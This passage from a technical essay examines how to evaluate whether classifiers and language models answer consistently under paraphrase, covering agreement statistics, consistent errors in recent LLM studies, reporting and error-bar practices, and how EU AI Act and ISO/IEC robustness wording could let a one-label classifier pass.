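Whether AC1 suits a test depends on why the answers are lopsided. Two doctors who rarely diagnose a rare disease have probably examined their patients and found them healthy, so it is reasonable to infer that they seldom guessed. A classifier that shows the same pattern may have learned only to give the most common label. Gwet's estimate excludes this possibility because his model assumes that any answer not chosen at random is correct.

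*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever raters are very likely to choose one particular outcome. That is poor advice for detecting one-label behaviour. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which has the same problem. It is 1 for the one-label classifier, 0.92 for the lopsided model and 0.85 for the balanced one.

*Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) used AC1 because the topics were rare, and removed a model from the ensemble if agreement rose by more than 10% without it. A model that never found a topic would agree with the others on most texts, so this filter might well keep it. The study also reported Fleiss' kappa for the same answers.

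The choice of score also affects how people describe the result. On a common scale, kappas of 0.41–0.60 are "moderate" and those of 0.61–0.80 are "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, one set of psychiatric ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so its agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1 because its categories were meant for kappa.

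### Chance-corrected accuracy

Kappa computed between a classifier's predictions on the original inputs and its predictions on their variants doesn't use the correct labels. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation compare predictions with the correct labels and correct that comparison for class balance.

Balanced accuracy is the share of items that the classifier gets right within each class, averaged over the classes. A classifier that gives every item the same label gets 100% in one class and 0% in the others, so it scores 50% with two classes and 33.3% with three, however uneven the class sizes are.

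For two classes, the Matthews correlation is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correctly labelled positive and negative items, *FP* is the number of negatives labelled positive and *FN* the number of positives labelled negative. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the correct labels and −1 if every prediction is wrong. For a one-label classifier the formula gives 0/0, which evaluators conventionally score as 0.

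Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation both correct the misleading F1 ranking on MRPC. A classifier that always answered "equivalent" had a slightly higher F1 than one that was right on 75% of each class. But the first has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a Matthews correlation of 0, while the second has 75% and 0.47.

Like plain accuracy, neither measure shows whether rewording changes individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out.

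Kappa can also compare predictions with correct labels, so readers have to check which comparison a paper makes. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how language models reason about individual characters, uses kappa this way for its two-label tasks. A classifier that always predicts the same label then has a kappa of 0 rather than an undefined one, as long as the correct labels vary. On MRPC, a classifier that always predicts the more common label has observed and expected agreement of 68%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies reworded prompts, but it uses kappa to measure agreement between different models given the same prompt.

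*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) reports kappa for the agreement between a model and human experts. For about 15,000 records that the model classified twice, it gives only the percentage with matching labels. If the model favors one category, that could raise the percentage, but readers couldn't detect this from the percentage alone.

A high kappa between two sets of predictions rules out a simple preference for one label, but not consistent errors. Suppose a developer swaps the codes for "entailed" and "not entailed" in an otherwise perfect classifier. On a balanced test, the kappa between its predictions on originals and variants is 1, but its accuracy is 0 and its Matthews correlation is −1.

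*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement across five runs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o as they labelled patterns of distorted thinking in text. GPT-4 was more consistent, and the study takes the agreement between runs as evidence that repeated labelling can produce "stable and reliable labels". The scores support calling the labels stable, but they don't show that the labels are accurate, because GPT-4 would have scored just as well if it had misread the same passages in the same way every time.

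## Errors that stay the same under every rewording

A classifier can use all its labels, score well above the majority baseline and still give the same wrong answer to every wording of some items. In the study by Verma and colleagues, for example, RoBERTa repeated 144 of its 182 errors after the items were paraphrased. Counting its labels or calculating kappa would not have revealed those errors.

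A model that has learned a false fact or applies the wrong formula will often make the same mistake however the question is worded. Even among models that don't give every input the same label, whether consistency is evidence of correctness therefore depends on how often consistent answers are wrong, which has to be measured.

### Financial questions put to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, took 200 items from each of four sets of financial questions. Three are multiple-choice sets from professional exams, two from levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) curriculum and one from the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth is FinQA, which requires the model to calculate a number from financial tables. They changed the items in up to ten ways, with three variants for each kind of change. The changes included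 paraphrasing, reordering the options, translating the question, adding irrelevant text and negating the question.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. Each observation covers one item under one kind of change, so it normally contains four answers. To get the consistency score, the entropy of those answers is divided by its highest possible value and the result is subtracted from one. The score is 1 when all the answers match. Zhang and colleagues call an observation consistent if it scores at least 0.8.

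| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) were consistent. Zhang and colleagues stress that a filter that accepts only consistent answers would let most of the errors through. But the odds of an error were about eight times higher for inconsistent observations than for consistent ones, and the filter would still cut the error rate by one-third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

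Both findings hold because almost 90% of the observations were consistent, and a low error rate in this large group produces more errors than a high error rate in the small one. The consistent group contained 60% of the errors. It would have contained about 90% if consistency were unrelated to correctness, so consistency does carry some information. A stronger objection than the 60% figure is that 5.8% of the accepted answers are still wrong and the filter can't identify them. It also rejects about two right answers for every error it removes.

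Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors repeated one identical wrong answer on every variant, and they take this as the main evidence of a stable failure, but the figure seems to reflect the mix of question formats. If three of four multiple-choice answers match, the score is only 0.59, so a score of 0.8 requires all four to be identical. The three multiple-choice sets produced 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, which is 77.7%, so none of the other 271, which came from FinQA, can have counted as identical. One possible reason is that a model can write the same number in several ways.

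Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the share of consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations, and the curve was nearly flat above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these errors are not borderline cases, but the scoring formula explains much of the result. With four multiple-choice answers, no score between 0.6 and 1 is possible, so the curve could hardly have moved there.

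The 23,170 observations come from only about 800 questions. Each question appears under several kinds of change and with up to six combinations of models that answer the questions, write the variants and check them, so one question that a model always gets wrong can add many consistent errors to the total. The percentages are therefore less certain than they would be with 23,170 independent observations, and the paper's very small p-values are unreliable because their calculation assumes independence.

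Negation is a separate case because it changes the correct answer, so giving the same answer to the original and negated versions is a sign of error. Negation accounts for only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors, so it hardly affects the total. For paraphrases alone, consistent errors made up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's observations and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's, close to the overall rate of 5.2%.

### Judges that pick the wrong answer in both orders

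Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, counted consistent errors by language models that judge which of two answers is better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge as consistent if it chose the same answer both times, so a judge that always picked the first answer shown would score zero for consistency. They also calculated how often the judge was right in both orders.

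| Judge | Same answer in both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 are equally consistent, but Haiku is right in both orders more often. For GPT-4o-mini, consistency overstates reliable judgement by almost 20 points.

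The gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues built the test. In every pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. Each of the 2,092 plain pairs also appears in a more formal style and in a version where only the flawed answer is padded to about twice its length. A judge biased toward long answers will choose the padded one in either order, which counts as a consistent error. GPT-4o-mini was right on both the plain and padded versions for only 51.0% of pairs, compared with 82.8% for the plain and formal versions. Some of its 19.9% therefore probably comes from a bias toward length, and the figure could be much lower on pairs whose answers are similar in length.

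Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap is small mainly because it made few errors of any kind. The errors it did make were still quite likely to remain after a swap. When a judge changes its choice after a swap, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. Sonnet changed its choice on 3.1% of pairs and was wrong both times on 1.6%, so about half of its wrong verdicts were consistent errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was about two-thirds.

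### Errors that recur when the prompt is repeated

Two independent studies looked for stable errors by sampling several answers to the same prompt, which is a weaker test than rewording.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning in 15 further samples. They count two answers as having the same meaning if an entailment model classifies each as entailing the other. In nine Qwen and Llama models answering science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. These models are now old, so the trend may not hold for newer ones. But it suggests that filtering by consistency might become less useful as models improve, because it would miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

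Tan and colleagues also tested programs that try to detect errors, including one that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be an error than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.82–0.92 when the errors were inconsistent but only 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since a self-consistent error has almost no variation to measure. Some right answers do vary, which can push the score below 0.5.

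Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Each participant drew 50 answers per question. The share of those answers that matched the most common one only weakly predicted whether that answer was correct, with rank correlations of 0.20–0.59.

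GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its agreement was the weakest sign of a correct answer. On 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its samples matched, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Participants wrote their own prompts, so Ding could check whether the errors depended on one person's instructions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. Each question had only about 2.5 participants on average, so this is modest evidence that errors persist when the instructions change.

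Some of the stability disappeared when Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. An error that recurs in 50 samples of one prompt can therefore depend on the position of an option, so the number of "consistent" errors depends on which changes the evaluator tries.

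Some consistent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Ding mentions a question for which the answer key lists B, although every tested model answered D. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer under every rewording is marked consistently wrong, so consistent errors are a sensible place to start checking a dataset's labels.

### Errors that different models share

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing models doesn't reveal consistent errors, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often failed on the same items. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 observations that both answered. The researchers report that this was 3.54 times the roughly 45 shared errors they expected if the models failed independently.

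This comparison mixes two quantities, because 45 is the expected number of shared errors of any kind. The actual number of those was 282, more than six times as many. But the expected number assumes that the models err independently, which is again unrealistic because some questions are harder than others. Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same item, and comparing their answers would then reveal the error.

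Ding's smaller check avoids this problem by including only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions (67%). Ding calculated that the two models' preferences for particular wrong options would produce a match on about 31%. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71% against an expected 38%), but chance could plausibly explain the 6 matches out of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7.

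Larger collections of models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

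Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their questions were open-ended, which allows many more wrong answers than a choice among a few options, and Llama was five times as large as Qwen and may have known more. Their measure was also stricter, because Llama had to repeat the error in every sample. A second model is therefore probably a better check on open answers than on a classifier's choice between two or three labels.

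### Consistency as a substitute for correct labels

Correct labels are expensive, and in finance, as Zhang and colleagues point out, rules on data often prevent firms from sharing them. Software testers have long faced a similar problem when they don't know what a program's output should be. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, describe one solution, called metamorphic testing, which checks whether several outputs stand in the right relation to each other. CheckList's invariance tests work this way. The argument for going further, and accepting consistent answers without labels, can be stated as follows:

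1. A rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the correct answer.
2. A model that changes its answer after such a rewording is therefore wrong at least once.
3. There are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so wrong answers tend to vary between wordings.
4. An answer that stays the same is therefore probably right.
5. A developer without labels can accept the stable answers and check only the others.

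If someone has checked that the variants have the same correct answer, a changed answer means that at least one of the answers is wrong. These studies don't weaken that use of consistency. They mainly weaken the premise that wrong answers vary between rewordings, since most of the errors on the financial questions stayed the same. The premise is especially doubtful for classifiers with two labels, because when both answers to a paraphrase pair are wrong, they always match.

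Whether a stable answer is "probably right" also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *s* the share of its wrong answers that are consistent and *c* the share of its right answers that are consistent. The error rate among consistent answers is

*es* / [*es* + (1 − *e*)*c*].

On the financial questions, *e* was 0.087, *s* was 0.60 and *c* was 0.93, which gives 5.8%. If *s* and *c* stayed the same but the model was wrong half the time, the result would be 39%. A developer can't work out any of these three quantities from the agreement rate and has to estimate them from labelled items. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend counting the consistent errors in a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field.

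The next table applies the same calculation to the three studies that give enough figures. "Kept" means the answer passed the study's own test of consistency. Zhang and colleagues varied the question, Ding repeated the prompt and required 80% agreement, and Li and colleagues swapped the two answers.

| Model and task | Share of items kept | Error rate, all items | Error rate, kept items | Share of errors kept |
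|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 90% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 77% | 52% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, GPQA | 59% | 42% | 28% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA (48 questions) | 88% | 42% | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging pairs | 81% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging pairs | 97% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 51% |

A filter unrelated to correctness would leave the error rate unchanged. Every filter here lowered it, but by widely varying amounts. Filtering cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate by almost half and GPT-4.1's by less than a tenth. The share of items kept did not predict the size of the reduction, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini were both fairly consistent but still wrong on a quarter to a half of the answers that passed.

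Consistency is still useful where a wrong but stable answer does little extra harm. Ding simulated a system that stops sampling once enough answers agree. It needed 60% fewer samples on average than a system that always drew 50, and made no more errors. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) retrained classifiers on different samples of the same data. They improved accuracy by declining to classify people on whom the classifiers disagreed, but they note that classifiers can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

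Choosing between models by their consistency is risky. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether their own output had that property. Models that were more consistent across the two tasks also reproduced more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a concept was not associated with more mistakes about that concept.

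With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. This kind of self-agreement is also not the same as stability under rewording. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes". A model that approved everything it produced would look consistent on many of their tests, just as a classifier that always gives the same label looks consistent on paraphrases.

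## What an evaluation report should contain

A report needs other figures besides consistency, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is as consistent as one that labels every paraphrase correctly. Most of these figures can be calculated from the answers the evaluator already collected by running the variants.

### A report on 100 pairs

The table compares the classifier from the earlier example of 100 paraphrase pairs with one that always answers "entailed". The correct label is "entailed" for half the pairs and "not entailed" for the rest. The example is invented, and the values marked "illustrative" are additions consistent with its four original counts.

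| Entry | Example classifier | One-label classifier | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs right twice / right then wrong / wrong then right / wrong twice | 70 / 8 / 6 / 16 | 50 / 0 / 0 / 50 | All failures have the same cause |
| Accuracy on originals | 78% | 50% | A classifier that rarely flips is rarely wrong |
| Accuracy on variants | 76% | 50% | Accuracy on the original wording holds for other wordings |
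| Agreement rate | 86% | 100% | A two-point drop in accuracy means that only two answers changed |
| All-correct rate | 70% | 50% | Every agreement is a success |
| Recall on "entailed" originals | 82% (illustrative) | 100% | High recall on one label shows skill |
| Recall on "not entailed" originals | 74% (illustrative) | 0% | Overall accuracy applies to each label |
| Originals labelled "entailed" | 54% (illustrative) | 100% | Perfect agreement must reflect some judgement of the text |
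| All-correct rate on label-changing pairs | 58% (illustrative) | 0% | A stable label means the classifier recognised the same meaning |

The four counts in the first row are the most useful entry because a reader can use them to calculate both accuracies, the agreement rate and the all-correct rate. With three labels, the evaluator should also split the pairs that were wrong both times into those with the same wrong label and those with two different wrong labels.

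The recall figures mean that the example classifier is right on 41 of the 50 entailed originals and 37 of the 50 non-entailed ones. It labels the other 13 non-entailed originals "entailed", so it gives that label to 54 originals in all.

A varied mix of labels is weak evidence of skill, since a coin toss would also produce one. The label-changing pairs, in which the two inputs have different correct labels, are a stricter test. In the illustrative figures, the example classifier changes its label on 70 of these 100 pairs, with both labels right in 58 pairs and both wrong in the other 12.

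### Separate scores, one strict score or an adjusted score

Few readers will study nine rows, so the evaluator must also choose which scores to put in the abstract or on a leaderboard. One option is to report accuracy and consistency separately. This works best when readers have different uses for the classifier, and Srikanth and colleagues argue that the tolerable amount of inconsistency depends on the application.

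A drawback of reporting accuracy and consistency as separate scores is that people can quote one without the other. The abstract by Verma and colleagues gives only the flip rates, stating that models changed their predictions on 8–16% of paraphrased examples. Readers of the abstract can't tell that the models near 16% were barely more accurate than guessing. Separate scores also don't produce a ranking when one model is more accurate and the other more consistent.

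A second policy is to publish only the all-correct rate. This suits a user who needs the right answer and can't control how people will phrase the question. If the bundles include variants that change the label, the rate also shows when a classifier relies on shortcuts. Gupta and colleagues consider such variants practical to write, because one expert can produce a contrast set of about 1,000 examples in a week.

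However, the all-correct rate does not show the cause of the failures. Suppose one classifier labels both items correctly in 70 of 100 pairs and both incorrectly in the other 30, while another labels both correctly in 70 pairs and exactly one correctly in the other 30. Both have an all-correct rate of 70%. The first has an accuracy of 70% and never changes its label within a pair. The second has an accuracy of 85% if its errors are evenly divided between originals and variants, and it changes its label in 30% of pairs. A developer could try to improve the second by taking a majority vote over several wordings of each item, but this would not help the first.

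The third policy is to report accuracy with a consistency score adjusted for it, such as relative consistency or the ratio of the flip rate to its expected value. This is most useful for testing whether a training method made a model more consistent than its gain in accuracy would explain. Johnson and Marasović give the example of T5, a language model trained to answer questions about cause and effect. An extra training objective raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and its all-correct rate from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100% with and without the objective, and they conclude that the method improved the model in the desired way.

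A score that is already at its maximum can't show a change in either direction. If the correct answers had been distributed at random, the all-correct rate would have been about 43% before the change and 59% after it. The model's actual rate went from 9 points above that average to 6 points above it, while relative consistency stayed at 100%.

An adjusted score can also rise because a model gets worse. In Johnson and Marasović's results on the CondaQA questions about negation, two versions of a model had the same all-correct rate, 42.9%, on one kind of edit. The second version was less accurate (66.3% versus 66.8%), yet its relative consistency was higher (30.4% versus 17.1%). These figures fit a test of 196 pairs on which both versions got 84 pairs fully right and the second got two fewer single answers right. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the second version had unlearned a few individual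 items without losing any complete pair. They may be right, but a difference of two answers is too small to show much about a training method.

On paraphrases, an adjusted score also gives a one-label classifier the best possible result, so readers still need the accuracy beside it.

The best default seems to be reporting the separate scores with the four counts and using the all-correct rate for any ranking. The main weakness of the all-correct rate is that it doesn't show why a classifier failed, but this matters less when readers can find the cause in the other figures. A study of training methods can reasonably add an adjusted score if it also reports the number of pairs.

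### Error bars for flip rates

A flip rate would come out slightly differently on another sample of items. If an evaluator measures a rate *p* on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

RoBERTa changed its label on 7.99% of the 1,126 pairs in PaRTE, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points and an interval of 6.4% to 9.6%. With only 100 pairs, the example's agreement rate of 86% has a margin of almost 7 points.

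This formula fails for a one-label classifier because it gives a margin of zero when there are no flips. An exact calculation shows that 100 independent pairs without a flip are still compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 3%.

BERT's flip rate on PaRTE was 9.50%, with a margin of 1.7 points. Its interval overlaps RoBERTa's, but this doesn't settle whether the models differ, because both answered the same items. A paired test compares them item by item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as

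√[Var(*d*)/*n*],

where *d* is the difference between the two models' scores on one item. For flips, *d* is 1 if only BERT changed its label, −1 if only RoBERTa did, and 0 if both or neither did. McNemar's test, a common choice for this kind of data, is based on the same counts.

An evaluation report should include each model's prediction on every item, so that anyone can run a paired test of the difference between models. For example, BERT flipped on 107 pairs and RoBERTa on 90, a difference of 1.5 points. If the models flipped independently, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin would fall below 1.5 points only if both models flipped on at least 61 of the same pairs, and the two flip rates don't show how many they shared.

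These calculations also assume that the pairs are independent, but some share an original. PaRTE had 1,178 pairs from 914 originals before Verma and colleagues' final check. Their counts imply that 782 originals had one variant and 132 had three (one with a paraphrased premise, one with a paraphrased hypothesis and one with both). If one of these 132 originals is hard for a model, its prediction may well flip on all three variants, so they provide less information than three unrelated pairs.

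Clustered standard errors account for correlation between results from the same original. They add a term to the variance for each pair of such results, which is positive if the two tend to fall on the same side of the average. The correction is small for PaRTE. Even if all the variants of an original always flipped together, RoBERTa's margin would grow only from 1.6 to about 2.0 points.

The correction matters more for large bundles. In bundles of *k* items, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

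1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two members of a bundle. When the result is whether an answer is right, ρ equals one minus the share of variance due to phrasing. For a one-label classifier on paraphrases, ρ is therefore 1. Eight paraphrases of a problem reveal no more about its accuracy than one does, and its true standard error is √8, or 2.8, times the uncorrected one. Consistent classifiers thus need a larger correction to their accuracy than erratic ones do.

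Recent work on language models suggests that evaluators often neglect such corrections. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors could be more than three times the usual ones when the same item was sampled repeatedly. It also reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

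*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. To account for paraphrases, the paper resamples whole questions. For PaRTE, an evaluator would draw originals at random with replacement, include all the variants of each one drawn, and recalculate the flip rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates gives a 95% confidence interval.

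The same study compares two samples from one unchanged model, where there is no true difference to find. Evaluators testing paraphrases could similarly run each original twice with identical wording. If 5% of labels change between those runs, an 8% flip rate under paraphrase is much less worrying than it would be if no labels changed.

### What to disclose about the variants

Readers need to know who wrote the variants, what the writers could see, who checked the variants and how many the checkers rejected, because error bars don't account for faults in the variants.

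In ParaNLU, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of the four datasets. The machine-written paraphrases were also closer to the originals. On δ-SNLI, for example, their average score for difference in vocabulary was 24.1, compared with 34.4 for the human ones. The instructions may explain part of this gap. Srikanth and colleagues showed the human writers the whole problem and, to encourage variety, a similarity score that updated as they typed, while the paraphrasing programs saw only the sentence to rewrite. The result therefore doesn't prove that people always write harder variants, and a newer model with the full context might close the gap. But if a report says only that a model wrote the paraphrases, readers can't judge how demanding the test was.

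The number of rejected variants helps readers judge how well the variants were written and checked. For ParaNLU, three workers each wrote three paraphrases of every problem. If all of them finished, they wrote 9,000 paraphrases, and the checks removed about one in seven to leave the final 7,782. In PaRTE, crowd workers' ratings eliminated 45% of the rated paraphrases.

When several paraphrases of a sentence passed, Verma and colleagues kept the one that the workers rated most similar in meaning to the original. This probably reduced the number of invalid variants but may also have made the test easier. A report should mention such a rule because readers can't infer it from the rejection count alone.

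In Zhang and colleagues' study of financial questions, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the variants, and the smaller GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them and passed 98.8%. The high pass rate could mean that nearly all the variants were valid or that the checker was lenient. Changing the checker shifted the share of consistent errors by less than one percentage point, which is reassuring, but both checkers could make the same mistakes. Having people check a random sample of the passed variants would give a direct estimate of how many were invalid.

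### Three figures for accepted answers

Zhang and colleagues propose that reports on consistency filters give three figures for each kind of rewording. The first is the error rate among the answers the filter accepts, called the certified set. The second is the share of all errors that are consistent. The third is the answer-collapse rate, which is the share of consistent errors in which the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

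The table gives these figures for the financial study and the two classifiers. For the classifiers, the filter accepts a pair if both labels match, and an error is a wrong label for the original input.

| | Financial study | Example classifier | One-label classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all answers | 8.7% | 22% | 50% |
| Error rate, certified set | 5.8% | 18.6% | 50% |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 60% | 73% | 100% |
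| Answer-collapse rate | 77.7% | 100% | 100% |

Although the overall error rate in the first row is not one of the three proposed figures, readers need it to see whether the filter helped. The filter accepts every answer from the one-label classifier, so it removes no errors. Without the second row, readers might assume that accepted answers are right, and without the third, they might assume that the filter catches most errors.

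The collapse rate can distinguish a repeated wrong answer from several different ones, but it is always 100% when there are only two labels and the filter requires identical labels. On the financial questions, the rate seemed to reflect the mix of question formats. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 100% for reordered options, relabelled options and reworded wrong options, which they consider especially worrying because filters often test such surface changes. But only multiple-choice questions have options to change, so a breakdown by answer format would be more informative than one by type of rewording alone.

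### The wording of the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". "Consistently" here means steady performance over time, not giving the same label to two wordings of the same input. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

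A classifier that gives every message the same label could meet part of this wording. Paraphrasing a message never changes the classifier's answer, and its accuracy stays the same as long as the class balance does. If 5% of messages are harmful and it labels them all harmless, its accuracy is 95%. If the share of harmful messages doubles, its accuracy falls to 90%, so it would not perform consistently under every change in conditions.

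A classifier that never finds a harmful message should fail the Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Recital 74 ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This classifier can't serve the purpose of finding harmful messages, and almost any working system would do better. But Article 15 doesn't name a metric or a minimum score, so a provider could still declare an accuracy of 95%. Reporting recall for each label would make the failure obvious.

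ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, define accuracy and stability separately. *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". A one-label classifier scores poorly under this definition on a balanced test, though the definition sets no minimum score. Standard 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under varying conditions". This is the same-accuracy meaning of robustness, and a one-label classifier satisfies it on paraphrases because its accuracy stays equally low.

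A later draft in the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), covers statistical tests in more detail. It defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which is the same-prediction meaning, so a one-label classifier is perfectly stable. Under two of the draft's rules, a system "shall be considered robust" on the property tested if a measure is below a threshold. One rule uses the drop in performance, and the other uses the share of failed test cases. On a paraphrase test that checks for unchanged labels, a one-label classifier has zero for both measures, so it passes at any positive threshold.

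Other methods in the draft could also favour a classifier that gives every input the same label. One treats low entropy in a model's predicted probabilities as a sign of robustness, and a classifier that always gives the same label with 100% confidence has zero entropy. Another treats a simpler set of outputs as more robust, and a single point is the simplest possible set. The draft restricts the second method to comparisons between models, but a one-label classifier would still rank as more robust in those comparisons.

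The draft also describes robustness as building on "an existing property of performance" and requires evaluators to choose metrics that suit the task. An evaluator who follows that principle would check accuracy first. But the pass rules don't require this check, so someone who applied them alone could certify a useless classifier. Adding a minimum recall for each label, or a minimum all-correct rate on label-changing pairs, would prevent this. The draft dates from December 2025 and may change.

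European standards bodies are writing their own framework to support the AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, it should let companies with certain high-risk systems obtain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. The project page for Part 2 of the German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft on "Accuracy and robustness" dated January 2027. In August 2026, DIN opened a separate project for a Part 4 on accuracy alone. If accuracy and robustness end up in separate documents, the robustness part will also need to require an accuracy result. Otherwise, a classifier that gives every input the same label could still pass it.
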